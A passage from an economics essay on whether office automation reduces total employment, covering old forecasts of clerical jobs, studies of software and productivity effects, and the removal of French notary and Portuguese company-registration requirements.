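The Bureau's forecast was the most accurate, while Leontief and Duchin's was several million too low. The Bureau's clerical group included cashiers, whom it now counts as sales workers. Without them, it forecast growth from 17.2 million jobs in 1982 to 21.4 million in 1995. The employer survey's count for 2000 was about 23 million, and a straight line between the 1982 and 2000 figures gives very nearly 21.4 million for 1995. The match is partly luck, since the Bureau redrew its categories in the meantime, but the forecast was clearly about right.

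Leontief and Duchin went wrong mainly in their assumptions about word processors. They assumed that a word processor would save 80 per cent of a typist's time and that 70 per cent of typists would have one by 1990, which together would cut the work of typing by 56 per cent. On the same assumptions, secretarial work would take 22 per cent fewer hours, a smaller reduction because most secretaries typed for only a fifth of the day. The 80 per cent figure came from a trade magazine, and other studies they cited found savings of between 20 and 50 per cent.

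Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work. Hunt and Hunt thought this untenable, because people who can easily change a document will ask for more drafts. Leontief and Duchin took their demand forecast from the Bureau and didn't let demand respond to lower costs, which is the error Layard warned against. Their model also, oddly, allowed no technical progress except in computers, so it predicted 46 per cent more farm workers by 1995.

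Roessner's forecast depended on technology that had not yet been invented. He asked small panels of industry experts when it would arrive, and concluded that machines able to read documents and recognise speech would be widely used by 1992, and that software would write itself by 1998. He therefore expected office technology to save 59 per cent of clerical time in banking by 2000. Hunt and Hunt objected that nobody could predict when such breakthroughs would come, and Roessner's dates turned out to be much too early.

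Hunt and Hunt expected clerical jobs to grow about as fast as other jobs or slightly more slowly. They were right until about 2000, by which time clerical jobs had grown by roughly a third since 1982 and total employment by 38 per cent. But they were much too confident about later years. They wrote that it would be "sheer folly" to base policy on the chance that clerical jobs might decline, and the decline began within twenty years of their book. They had also said, however, that no one could usefully forecast more than ten years ahead. Leontief and Duchin were right that computers would eventually reduce the number of clerks, but they expected this at least a decade too soon.

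Secretaries are the clearest case where the pessimists were closer to right. The Bureau forecast 30 per cent more secretaries by 1995, and Hunt and Hunt wrote that their number would "definitely increase". Leontief and Duchin predicted a fall of 7 per cent. Secretaries and administrative assistants now make up about the same share of American jobs as in 1920, according to Forked Lightning, and only senior executives still have their own assistant.

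## Does automating clerical work change total employment?

When automation replaces clerks, they no longer have those wages to spend. People who argue that automation can't reduce total employment usually overlook this and count only the jobs created elsewhere when somebody spends the savings.

### The clerks' own spending

Suppose a few insurance companies employ forty clerks at $50,000 a year each, for a total of $2 million. They replace all forty with software that costs $0.5 million a year, and competition forces them to pass the whole saving on to customers. For simplicity, suppose also that the software firm spends all its revenue on wages and that everyone spends everything they earn.

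| Who | Change in yearly spending on other things |
|---|---|
| Insurance customers | +$1.5 million |
| Software workers | +$0.5 million |
| The forty clerks | −$2 million |
| Total | none |

Shops, builders and restaurants sell as much as before, so they have no reason to hire anyone. If software workers earn $100,000 each, the software firm adds five jobs and total employment falls by thirty-five. The saved wages stay in the economy but don't add to total spending, because the clerks were already spending them.

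Total employment changes if people spend more or less than they earn. If the clerks live on savings or unemployment benefit for a year and still spend $1 million, spending on other things rises by $1 million, enough for twenty jobs at the clerks' old pay. If the government raises taxes to pay for the benefit, taxpayers spend less, which offsets part of this gain. If customers put a third of their gain in the bank and nobody borrows it, spending falls by $0.5 million, and people outside insurance lose their jobs as well.

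Krugman's hot-dog parable avoids this problem by assuming that people buy more as soon as the economy can make more. That may well happen, but it needs an explanation, because moving $2 million from one group to another doesn't create extra demand.

### How the jobs can return

The economy in the example could produce more than it does, because forty people are available for work. They find jobs if total demand grows enough to employ them, which can happen in several ways.

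Lower prices are the most direct way automation can create jobs elsewhere. For example, customers might have paid $2 million for clerks' work and now pay $0.5 million for the software that replaced them. If their other spending is unchanged, total spending falls by $1.5 million, but there is still as much money in circulation. Unless people want to hold more cash than before, they will spend the difference, which is enough for thirty jobs at the clerks' old pay. This works only if prices fall, and many firms change their prices only occasionally, while a firm with few competitors may keep the saving. People worried about their own jobs may also prefer to hold on to the cash.

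A central bank can speed this up. When inflation is low and people are out of work, it can cut interest rates so that households borrow to buy houses and cars, and firms borrow to expand. But central bankers may take years to notice that the economy can produce more. If interest rates are already close to zero, they have little room to cut.

Firms may invest more because office work has become cheaper, as American banks did when they opened branches that each needed fewer tellers. Building the computers also takes workers. But a firm that can serve its existing customers with fewer people may also need fewer desks and buildings, so it may invest less if its sales aren't growing.

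Wages can adjust as well. Forty clerks looking for work will compete with other applicants, and if pay falls, some employers will hire people they couldn't afford before. But employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, and minimum wages limit how far pay can fall in the lowest-paid jobs. Lower wages also leave workers with less to spend, so they raise employment much more if prices or interest rates also fall. And a clerk who isn't trained as a nurse or an electrician can't get those jobs by accepting lower pay.

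New products can lead people to spend money they would otherwise have saved. Nobody can plan on this, because a new product may take decades to arrive, may come from abroad, or may need very few people to make it.

Total employment has grown over the long run, so some combination of these effects has made up for the jobs lost to automation. Total employment doesn't measure how long a displaced clerk waits for another job or what that job pays.

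### When every firm automates at once

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an economy in which the lost spending of replaced workers matters a great deal. Several identical firms sell to the same public, which includes their own workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the worker then buys less from all the firms.

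The loss of sales per displaced worker is

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers replace through new jobs or benefits. With N firms, each firm's own share of the loss is ℓ/N.

For the clerks, w is $50,000 and the software costs $12,500 per clerk, so the saving is $37,500. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use 0.5 for λ and 0.3 for η as an illustration, which makes the lost sales $17,500 per clerk. If there are ten firms, the one that automates bears only $1,750 of that loss and gains $35,750, while the ten together gain $20,000. In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, and firms stop when the extra difficulty uses up the gain. Ten firms would therefore automate about 1.8 times as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits. They would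 do so even if they all foresaw the result, because a firm that held back would lose the saving and still lose sales because of the others' cuts.

The loss would be larger if displaced workers found no other income and had spent all their pay on these firms' products. Replacing each worker would then cost the firms a combined $50,000 in sales and save $37,500 in wages. Two competing firms would still automate because each would bear only $25,000 of the lost sales, while a single firm would not because it would bear the full $50,000.

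The lost demand is largely an assumption of the model. In the basic version, the savings go to owners who spend none of their income on the firms' products, whereas in the insurance example they go to customers who spend all of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also choose the share of pay that displaced workers replace, so their model can't show whether jobs return. They later relax some of these assumptions and report that flexible wages and spending by owners reduce the problem without removing it. They propose taxing each automated task by the amount of sales that the firm's rivals lose as a result.

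In a related result, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) find that firms automate too much when displaced workers can't borrow while they look for a new job. Savings or a credit line would let a displaced clerk keep paying the rent and buying groceries for a few months. Without either, the clerk has to cut back at once, so spending falls further just when employers are deciding whether to hire.

### A year or two of fewer hours

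If demand catches up slowly, working hours should fall when technology improves and recover later. In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006), the economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball found this pattern in American data.

Technology was hard to measure. Economists usually start with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and equipment doesn't explain. But output per hour rises in a boom even without new technology, because people work harder and machines stand idle less often. In the working-paper version, Basu and colleagues used changes in hours per worker to estimate changes in effort, which nobody records. They reasoned that a firm that needs more work done will ask its staff to work both longer and harder. They made this correction industry by industry, along with others for economies of scale and market power, then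 added up the results. The corrected measure varies about half as much from year to year as the usual one.

When technology improved, total hours worked fell within the year, then rose with a lag of up to two years. Output hardly changed at first, then grew strongly. Business investment fell sharply before recovering, which supports the concern that firms need less equipment when their sales don't change, but households immediately bought more houses and durable goods.

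Basu and colleagues think slow-moving prices are the most likely explanation. If prices don't change, customers buy about as much as before, so when each hour of work produces 2 per cent more, firms need about 2 per cent fewer hours. Once prices come down, people buy more and firms hire again. A central bank could prevent the dip by cutting interest rates immediately, but in practice it learns about the improvement too late. The best support for this account comes from Italy, where Marchetti and Nucci (2004) applied the same method to individual firms and had data on how often each one changed its prices. Technology improvements reduced the use of labour and equipment only at firms that rarely changed their prices.

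Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson, in *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock*, used an earlier version of the same technology series and concluded that hours rise rather than fall. The result depends partly on whether the statistical model uses the level of hours per person or its change from one period to the next. Fernald, in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements*, replied that these methods are extremely sensitive to slow shifts in productivity growth, such as the slowdown in the early 1970s and the acceleration in the mid-1990s. Once he allowed for these shifts, hours fell sharply with either measure of hours.

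The correction for effort is a weak point. If it subtracts too much in years when people work long hours, technology will look worse than it was in those years, and hours will seem to fall when technology improves even if they don't. The result is more credible because quite different methods give a similar answer. For example, Basu and colleagues cite Shea (1998), who measured technology by patents and research spending and found that better production processes eventually reduced the use of labour.

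The technology series covers every kind of improvement in every industry, not just office software. Office software may have a different effect because firms adopt it gradually. If a firm takes three years to learn a new accounting package, prices and interest rates have more time to adjust.

### Places that adopted more office software

Dillender and Forsythe's study of computerised office work is the closest direct test. They compared 741 commuting zones (groups of American counties within which people travel to work) and measured software use by counting the kinds of software named in job advertisements for clerical workers.

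Simply comparing employment in places that use more and less software would be misleading because places don't adopt software at random. The Cleveland Fed (2025), a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that firms invest more in computing per clerical employee in expensive cities. An accounting assistant costs far more in New York than in Billings, Montana, so software that replaces part of the assistant's work saves more money in New York. Expensive cities also differ from cheap ones in many other ways that affect employment.

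Dillender and Forsythe therefore predicted each zone's software use from information that its current economy couldn't have influenced much. For each clerical occupation, they took the average number of kinds of software mentioned in job advertisements from the rest of the country, then weighted the occupations according to the zone's industries in 2000.

Suppose one town had many law firms in 2000 and another had many warehouses. Law firms employ a lot of secretaries, and advertisements for secretaries mentioned an average of 0.9 kinds of software in 2007 and 1.7 in 2016. Warehouses employ stock clerks, and the average in advertisements for those jobs stayed at about 0.2. The method therefore predicts a large rise in software use for the first town and almost none for the second, regardless of what employers in either town actually did. If clerical employment then falls further in the first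 town, software is a likely cause, unless towns with law firms were changing for some other reason. Dillender and Forsythe repeated the exercise using local industries in 1970, when few offices had computers.

A one-standard-deviation rise in software use cut the clerical share of employment by about 1 percentage point, or 7 to 8 per cent of that share, whichever year's industries were used.

Yet total employment rose by about 1,020 for every 100,000 people aged 15 to 65, or about 1 percentage point. Clerical employment fell by about 580, so other occupations must have gained about 1,600. About 960 of these were in white-collar occupations, which Dillender and Forsythe define as non-clerical occupations in which over 40 per cent of workers had degrees in 2000. That includes teachers and many health workers as well as managers and accountants. Forsythe told the University of Illinois news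 service, which was reporting on an earlier version of the paper, that the growth came in the jobs that office support workers assist.

The gains went almost entirely to one group.

| Group | Change in share with a job, percentage points | Change in yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Women with degrees | +2.3 | no clear change |
| Women without degrees | no clear change | −5% |
| Men with degrees | no clear change | −2% |
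| Men without degrees | no clear change | −3% |

Most clerical workers are women without degrees. Employment among women without degrees held up on average, so those who would have become clerks presumably found other work, but the group's pay fell more than any other group's. Pay fell by 6 per cent in the mostly female occupations that need no degree, such as food preparation and health care support, as one would expect if would-be clerks were competing for those jobs. People stay in work partly because pay falls in the jobs still open to them.

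### How firm is the local result?

The decline in clerical work is the more reliable finding. It holds in most of Dillender and Forsythe's checks, but the estimated decline becomes small and uncertain when they compare changes over four or five years instead of using yearly figures.

The rise in total employment is less certain. Zones with the highest predicted software use tended to be large and fast-growing, so they might have gained jobs anyway. When Dillender and Forsythe left out zones with over a million people, the employment gain shrank from 1.0 points to 0.4, and the margin of error included zero. The gain almost vanished when they adjusted for each zone's current education, industries and female employment, but that check is too strict. Women are about half the population, so adjusting for their employment rate removes much of the effect on total employment. Dillender and Forsythe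 also found a gain of 0.8 points in a version that relied on the share of people who worked in bus and city transport in 1970. They chose that industry because its size wasn't related to later population growth.

Some of the gain may also reflect a change in who lives in these places. Only women with degrees became more likely to have a job. Their employment rate rose by 2.3 points, but they are perhaps a seventh of the working-age population, so this adds only about a third of a point to the overall rate. The rest must come mostly from an increase in the number of graduates, who are more likely to work than other people. This is a rough calculation from imprecise estimates. If clerical software led local people to get degrees, as Dillender and Forsythe think possible, the extra jobs are partly its effect. But if the graduates moved in from elsewhere, the places they left lost those workers.

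The claims about pay have weakened over time. The abstract of the 2019 version reported that total wages per head of population rose with software use. The main estimate in the 2022 version is a rise of about 1 per cent, which could be due to chance. NBER's summary of a "modest positive effect on wages and employment" fairly describes the central estimates but makes them sound more certain than they are.

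The study begins in 2007, resumes in 2010 and ends in 2016, so it mostly covers the recovery from a deep recession. Cities with many law firms, banks and insurers may have recovered faster for reasons unrelated to spreadsheets.

### From towns to a country

Even a perfect comparison of towns wouldn't measure the effect on national employment. Suppose a country has two towns of equal size, and only the first adopts new office software. Its insurers become cheaper and take customers from insurers in the second, so 500 jobs move to the first town. A researcher comparing the towns would find a difference of 1,000 jobs, because one gained 500 and the other lost 500, although the country gained none.

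The comparison can also miss jobs. If customers in both towns pay less for insurance and spend the savings at restaurants, each town might gain 300 restaurant jobs. The country gains 600 jobs, but the difference between the towns doesn't change. The comparison also misses jobs created by a cut in interest rates, which reaches every town at once, and jobs at the software company, which may be in neither town. Dillender and Forsythe adjust for everything that affects all zones equally in a given year. Without this adjustment, they would mistake the effects of the recession for effects of software, but it also removes any effect that software had on the whole country.

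Local studies may therefore overstate the national gain or understate it, and there is no way to tell which from the local figures alone.

National employment totals don't show whether automating clerical work changes the number of jobs either. American clerical jobs fell by roughly 200,000 a year between 2000 and 2023, little more than the smallest monthly change in total employment that the payroll survey can reliably detect. Recessions, retirement and immigration change the total by much more. Official job projections don't measure the effect, because they assume full employment.

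### Losses in one industry and gains in others

One way to get closer to a national figure is to follow the effects from industry to industry. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, did this for 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, using growth in total factor productivity as their measure of automation. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries rather than its own, so French banks were assigned the average for banks elsewhere in the sample. They did this on the assumption that new technology reaches most rich countries at about the same time.

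They then estimated how employment responded in the industry itself, the industries that buy from it, those that sell to it, and the whole economy as incomes rose. The average yearly effects on total employment were as follows.

| Where jobs change | Effect on total employment, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| In the industry that becomes more productive | −0.22 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 |
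| In industries that sell to it | +0.05 |
| Everywhere, through higher incomes | +0.30 |
| Net effect | +0.48 |

Over 37 years, job losses within industries added up to about 8 per cent of employment, but the net effect was a gain of nearly a fifth. When an industry became more efficient, the biggest gains outside it went to its customers. Shops, hotels and other businesses, for example, could expand as the wholesalers, banks and telephone companies they depended on improved. If this applies to clerical work, a cheaper payroll service may eliminate jobs at the payroll bureau and add some at the restaurants that use it.

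Richard Rogerson, an economist whose comments appear alongside the study, doubts that a national effect like this can be estimated from industry data. His criticism applies most to the effect of higher incomes, which Autor and Salomons estimated from how employment in one industry moves when the rest of the economy grows. Employment and output rise together in any boom, whether the cause is technology, government spending or a larger population. Rogerson also pointed out that for much of the twentieth century, productivity grew steadily while the share of people with jobs stayed about the same. If productivity growth created this many extra jobs, you would expect that share to have risen. The three effects other than income add up to a gain of 0.18 per cent a year, though they depend on similar assumptions.

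A second commentator, John Haltiwanger, objected to the productivity measure because 45 per cent of American industries in the data had falling productivity over the long run, which is hard to believe if the measure represents technology. He also noted that a similar study by Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) found that employment rises in the industry that becomes more productive.

The measure looks especially poor for office work. Accountancy and bookkeeping firms are in a category with computer services, research and other business services, where measured productivity fell by 1.65 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have dropped by almost half between 1970 and 2007, the years in which these firms replaced paper ledgers with computers. Hours worked in the category grew by 4.6 per cent a year. Measured productivity probably fell because statisticians can't measure the output of an accountant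 or a lawyer well. Most clerks work in other industries, where the study can't separate the effect of accounting software from that of new factory machinery.

Autor and Salomons found that productivity growth reduced the share of income that goes to workers, even though total employment grew. Unlike the job losses, this reduction wasn't offset in other industries. They estimate that productivity growth lowered the share by about 6 percentage points over the period, from about 67 per cent. Owners tend to spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, so a fall in the workers' share also weakens the spending that new jobs depend on.

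### Who receives the savings in Europe

*Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage, 2022) estimates how European employment changed between 1999 and 2010 as computers and other machines took over routine tasks. These are tasks that follow set rules, and they include much clerical work. An earlier version of the paper covers 238 regions.

In Gregory and colleagues' model, automation has two opposing effects on employment. Firms need fewer people for routine tasks, but their costs fall, so they can charge less and sell more, both at home and to other regions. They then need more workers for the tasks that machines can't do. People who earn the extra income spend some of it locally, which supports jobs in shops and services. Gregory and colleagues found that job losses were large, but extra demand more than offset them, so total employment grew. According to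 Autor and Salomons, the earlier version of the study found that middle-skilled jobs declined even though the total rose.

The European study avoids one problem with comparing towns because its model includes trade between regions. If a firm in Lyon wins customers from a firm in Milan, the model can count both the gain and the loss. However, the European total depends on whether the model correctly describes how people respond to lower prices and where they spend their income. The estimate also combines clerks with machine operators and other routine workers, so office automation alone could have reduced employment despite the net gain.

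Gregory and colleagues add that the number of new jobs depends on who receives the gains. If the insurers in the earlier example are in Spain and the software firm is in California, the $0.5 million the insurers pay for software supports jobs in California. Customers in Spain have $1.5 million more to spend, but the clerks have $2 million less, so spending there falls by $0.5 million unless Californians buy more from Spain. If the insurers keep the saving as profit and their shareholders live abroad, Spain could lose the full $2 million.

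## What happens to jobs when a required step, such as a notary's, is removed?

A builders' merchant can decide how much bookkeeping to buy, but anyone who buys a house in France must use a notary. When a government drops a requirement like this, the work can disappear quickly, even if it was cheap. The effect on total employment then depends mostly on what the simpler procedure makes possible. If registering a company no longer requires a notary, jobs in new firms can easily outnumber the notarial jobs lost, but a similar gain is much less likely for house sales.

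### One deed per sale

French notaries have a monopoly on making deeds official. They vouch for the date, keep the original and issue copies, as Verdier, Leclercq and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bilan des mesures de la loi de 2015 pour la croissance*, a review by government inspectors. For a house sale, they also draft the deed and check who owns the property and whether anybody else has a claim on it. An American notary public only witnesses the signing and isn't responsible for the contract's terms. Dropping the notary's step would save a few minutes in America but take away much of a French office's work, since half of the five million French deeds in 2023 concerned property.

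Each house sale requires one deed, whatever the notary charges, and the fee is small compared with the price of the house. Lower fees therefore lead to hardly any extra sales, and the number of deeds depends mainly on the property market.

French figures since 2022 fit this. Property transfers fell by 28 per cent in two years as interest rates rose and banks lent less, according to the competition authority's opinion on notaries, *Avis n° 26-A-03 du 25 février 2026*. Official fees didn't change in that time. The authority's press summary, *L'Autorité recommande au Gouvernement la création d'offices supplémentaires* (2026), reports 5.3 million deeds of all kinds in 2022, then falls of 8 and 4 per cent, or about 12 per cent in all.

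Staff numbers at French notaries' offices fell by about 10 per cent over two years. Offices made 894 people redundant in 2024, compared with 19 in 2022, according to the Conseil supérieur du notariat's *Accord de branche du 16 octobre 2025*. This agreement between notaries and unions lets struggling offices cut hours instead of jobs, normally by up to 40 per cent. Staff get 70 per cent of their gross pay for the hours they don't work. The office may not make them redundant in the meantime, so it will report fewer hours but the same number of jobs.

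(Published staff totals suggest a larger fall, from 69,011 at the end of 2022, in the Conseil supérieur du notariat's *Rapport annuel du notariat 2022*, to just over 58,000 in 2025. That would be about 16 per cent, but the two totals may not cover the same people.)

### Software under an unchanged law

Arguments about notaries often mix up three changes that affect jobs differently. Software may do part of a notary's work while the law still requires that work, the law may stop requiring it, or the law may let more people do it.

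The fixed-work argument is strongest when software does part of the work and the law stays the same. Clients need the same number of deeds as before, so every hour that software saves on a deed is an hour less work for notaries' offices. The notary's own job is safer than the clerks', because the law still requires a notary to sign.

French notaries had made one million electronic deeds by February 2015 and 20 million by October 2021. By then, they signed over 90 per cent of deeds electronically. Yet their staff grew from 49,112 in 2015 to 64,200 in 2021, according to Echo du Mardi's *Publication des rapports annuels du notariat* (2022). This doesn't show that the software created jobs. The property market was booming by the end of that period, and signing on a screen saves little of the time spent drafting a deed and checking ownership. AI systems can help with drafting and checking too,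 and according to the 2025 agreement, AI is expected to affect some jobs in notaries' offices heavily in the near future.

### More notaries for the same deeds

A retiring French notary can name a successor, who pays for the office. Before 2015 the government rarely authorised new offices, so young notaries had few other ways to set up on their own. A law passed that year let qualified candidates open offices in areas where the competition authority saw a need, and officials drew lots among the applicants.

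By the end of 2024, the number of notaries had risen from 9,822 to 17,305 and the number of offices from 4,588 to 7,027, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Bilan des mesures de la loi de 2015 pour la croissance* (2026), a summary of the inspectors' review.

Part of the growth in the number of notaries probably comes from clerks changing title. The number of salaried notaries, who work in somebody else's office, rose from little more than a thousand in 2016 to 5,406 in 2024, which accounts for more than half of the overall increase in notaries. The competition authority attributes some of this rise to the end of a rule that let certain clerks take clients' signatures. An office that relied on such a clerk now needs a notary for the same task, and the clerk may have qualified as one.

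Staff numbers are a better guide to employment, and they grew faster after the reform. A 2014 pamphlet against the planned changes, the Chambre des Notaires de Paris' *Argumentaire contre le « projet MONTEBOURG »*, gives 48,000 staff at the end of 2013, not many fewer than in 2015. New offices can't create house sales, but they can raise the hours of work per deed, because each one needs somebody to answer the telephone and keep its accounts. It is hard to tell how much of the growth came from this and how much from the property boom. The reform left out Alsace and Moselle, so comparing staff numbers there with those in the rest of France would help. The competition authority's ten-year review, *Avis n° 25-A-09 du 31 juillet 2025*, uses the region as a control group for the turnover of established offices, but not for staff numbers.

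Notaries' average income fell from €242,000 in 2016 to €190,000 in 2024. The inspectors blame the property slump more than the regulated fees, which fell by only 3.3 per cent. The same deeds were also divided among more notaries. According to the competition authority, notaries as a group still kept €2.3 billion of their €8.6 billion turnover in 2024. That sum covers their own work as well as their profit, but lower fees could still reduce owners' incomes before any clerks lose their jobs.

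### Bastiat's broken railway

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the classic argument against keeping a step because it employs people. *A Negative Railroad*, a chapter of his *Economic Sophisms* from the 1840s, discusses a proposal to leave a gap at Bordeaux in the railway from Paris to Spain. A Monsieur Simiot had argued that forcing goods and passengers to stop there would bring business to boatmen, porters and hotel owners. Bastiat replied that Angoulême, Poitiers, Tours and Orléans could ask for gaps on the same grounds, since each gap would add to what people spent on porters and storage. The country would end up with a railway made entirely of gaps, which he called a negative railway.

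Bastiat's example proves that the porters' wages are a cost of the journey. If they were a benefit, every extra gap in the track would make the country richer. But it doesn't prove that the porters find other jobs once somebody closes the gap.

Bastiat thought that dismissed workers would find other work. In *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850), he imagines a man who pays two workers a franc each until he sets up ropes and weights that let one of them do the job alone. Everybody sees the dismissed worker, but few people notice the franc the man has saved, which Bastiat expects him to spend on hiring that worker for something else. That may happen, but as with the insurance clerks, it depends on whether total spending grows enough to employ everyone.

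In the same work, Bastiat defends middlemen such as grain merchants, whom French socialists accused of taking a cut and adding nothing. When Paris was hungry and the wheat was in Odessa, somebody had to fetch it, and he thought competing merchants would do so more cheaply than the government. Parisians could refuse to buy from a merchant who charged too much. A French house buyer can choose between notaries but has to use one, so paying a notary doesn't show that the buyer thinks the service is worth the money.

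### Registering a company in an hour

Portugal is a good example of what happens when people no longer have to buy a notary's services. Before 2005, founding a company there required visits to several agencies, 11 procedures, 20 forms, 54 to 78 days and almost €2,000 in fees. In July 2005, the government began to open counters where founders could complete the whole process in about an hour for €360. They chose a company name from a list, used standard articles of association, and no longer needed a public deed. In 2007, the notaries' association threatened to take the programme to court.

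The old procedure remained available, but more than 70 per cent of new firms used the counters in the years up to 2008. Most founders evidently didn't think the old formalities were worth over €1,600 more and a two-month wait.

In *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, Branstetter, Lima and colleagues measured the effect on jobs using the programme's gradual expansion, from four of Portugal's 308 counties at the start to 144 by the end of 2009. Within each county and year, they compared the months after a counter opened with the months before, adjusting for the season and for national industrial production. The number of new firms wasn't already rising in the ten months before a counter opened, so it is less likely that the government had simply picked places that were about to grow.

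The counters raised the number of new firms by about 17 per cent and the number of jobs in new firms by about 22 per cent. Branstetter and colleagues estimate the national effect over two years at 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs. The jobs estimate is imprecise, with a range from almost nothing to about twice the central figure.

Even the central figure is small in a labour force of 5.5 million. *Prometheus unbound?* (2014), the researchers' plain-language summary, says that deregulation of this kind doesn't produce another Steve Jobs but "opens another convenience shop around the corner". The extra firms were mostly in farming, construction and retail, and the number that started with more than five employees didn't clearly rise. Firms that started after a counter opened were about 4 percentage points less likely to survive for two years. They may also have paid 2 or 3 per cent less, though that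 result could be due to chance. You would expect the extra firms to be modest, because a founder with an excellent idea would have paid the €2,000 anyway.

Some of the 17,500 jobs may have replaced jobs elsewhere, for example where a new grocer took customers from an old one. Branstetter and colleagues found no clear change in employment at established firms in the same counties, which is weak evidence against such displacement. They didn't count the jobs lost in notaries' offices. They also can't say how much of the gain came from dropping the deed, because the fees, forms and waiting time changed on the same day.

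Mexico also simplified business registration, in different municipalities at different times, and *License To Sell* (Bruhn, 2011) used the timing in a similar way. The number of registered businesses rose by 5 per cent and the number of people in paid employment by 2.2 per cent. Most of the new owners had been employees. People who already ran unregistered businesses were no more likely to register them, so the increase wasn't just existing businesses becoming official. But the new competition reduced the income of established businesses by 3 per cent, so part of what the new businesses earned came from their rivals.

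### How many of the new jobs have to be additional?

The notaries' loss is easier to estimate than the gain. Suppose a country registers 100,000 companies a year, and each registration takes five hours of work in a notary's office. That is 500,000 hours a year, or about 300 full-time jobs at 1,650 hours each. If dropping the requirement leads to 5,000 extra companies with one job each, total employment doesn't fall as long as at least 300 of those jobs, or 6 per cent, don't replace jobs elsewhere.

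The answer depends on how long the notary's work takes and how many founders it was putting off.

| Notarial hours per company | Full-time jobs lost | Share that must be additional, 5,000 extra jobs | Share that must be additional, 1,000 extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 1% | 6% |
| 5 | 303 | 6% | 30% |
| 20 | 1,212 | 24% | more than all of them |

These sums assume that none of the notaries' staff find other work, which is too pessimistic. They also leave out the staff at the new counters. At one hour per company, the counters would need about 64 people, so the net loss in the five-hour case would be about 240 jobs.

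Portugal's reform seems to have created far more jobs than it removed. The data used by Branstetter and colleagues contain about 20,000 new firms a year. Registering them would have employed about 60 people at five notarial hours per firm, or about 240 at twenty. The reform added an estimated 8,750 jobs a year in new firms, so even at twenty hours, fewer than 3 per cent of those jobs had to be additional to the economy to offset the lost notarial work. The data leave out firms without employees, so the true loss would be somewhat larger, but those firms would have to outnumber the ones in the data many times over to change the result.

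Company registration is a favourable case for job creation because a new company may hire people. A cheaper house sale mostly transfers an existing house to a new owner. If France stopped requiring a notary for house sales, there would probably be few extra sales to offset the lost work. Any new jobs would have to come mainly from what buyers did with the money they saved, or from others taking over the notaries' checks.

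### Tax returns that arrive filled in

In Denmark and several other countries, the tax office fills in most employees' tax returns using reports from employers and banks. Taxpayers check the return and correct any mistakes. They still have to pay the tax, but most have little left to prepare.

The effect of pre-filled returns on tax preparers depends on who their clients are. Suppose a preparer has 400 clients who each have one employer and one bank account and take half an hour, and 200 who have rented flats or small businesses and take two hours each. If all the simple cases switch to pre-filled returns, the preparer loses two-thirds of the clients but only a third of the hours. The share of income lost could differ from a third, because a fixed fee for a simple return can be very profitable.

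Some of the remaining clients may also have simple returns. In Australia, where the tax office has long pre-filled returns, most individuals still filed through a tax agent in the early 2020s. Some have complicated affairs, while others want advice on deductions or someone to hold responsible if the return is wrong. Pre-filling removes the copying of figures, so it reduces jobs only to the extent that people were paying for copying.

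### Is the step worth having?

Defenders of notaries say that the work serves a purpose, like stopping a train at Bordeaux to inspect its brakes. In their pamphlet, the Paris notaries credit the profession with a secure property market and "preventive justice", which means dealing with problems before they become lawsuits. They also mention lasting jobs, which is Monsieur Simiot's argument. Verdier and colleagues add that clients know far less than the professional and can't easily judge the quality of a deed. A buyer may not discover a mistake until years later, when trying to sell.

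Suppose the notary's checks on a property sale cost €2,000, and a dispute over ownership costs the parties and the courts €100,000. The checks pay for themselves if they prevent at least one dispute in every 50 sales. If a land registry or the buyer's own lawyer would have caught half of those problems anyway, the notary's checks are worth the money only if at least one sale in 25 would lead to a dispute if nobody checked. That rate seems high for ordinary flats, but it may be realistic for farmland with a dozen heirs.

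The usual reply is that strict rules don't provide the promised protection. Branstetter and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of the rules for starting a business and found little evidence of benefits such as better products or less pollution. This reply is strong for company registration, since a bad grocer soon loses customers. It is weaker for house sales, where a buyer with a defective title may lose a home.

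People may also pay for the checks when the law doesn't require a notary. In the United States, which has no notaries of the French kind, title searchers, lawyers and title insurers do much of the same checking. Buyers and their banks want to know who owns a house before they hand over the money. If France dropped the requirement, some of the work would move to other offices. France's competition authority has proposed narrowing the notaries' monopoly. Interfimo, a lender to the professions, summarises one version in which a private contract or a lawyer's deed would be enough for certain transactions. Clients who chose the lawyer's deed would still pay for office work, though those who signed a private contract might not.

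### Cheaper compliance and new rules

A law can also add a required step, and cheap software may make that more likely. A minister who wants companies to file a new report has to expect complaints about the cost. If software can produce the report in a minute, the complaints are weaker and the minister may well go ahead. Demand for paperwork could then be elastic even though no client wants more of it, because the government decides the quantity and others pay for it.

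The registrars of France's commercial courts, who record companies and their documents, may be an example. Verdier and colleagues report that the registrars' duties have grown considerably with the move to a single national register of businesses and a new register of claims on movable property. Much of the filing is now electronic, and routine filings in the overseas territories take a day or two instead of months or even years. Yet the number of registrars fell from 231 in 2015 to 220 in 2025. These figures count only the heads of the registries, who may now employ more clerks.

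The American accounting rules that led to a surge in hiring required qualified people to examine the accounts and take responsibility for them. Rules that only require a company to report figures it already has on its computers add very little work, even when there are many of them.

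## What do the figures since 2022 show about office jobs?

American banks, insurers, consultancies and software companies together employ fewer people than they did in early 2023, although they produce more. It is harder to tell how much of the decline in employment is due to AI. The decline began before most offices made much use of AI, and the studies that try to isolate AI's effect look at different workers and get different results.

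### 1.5 million missing jobs

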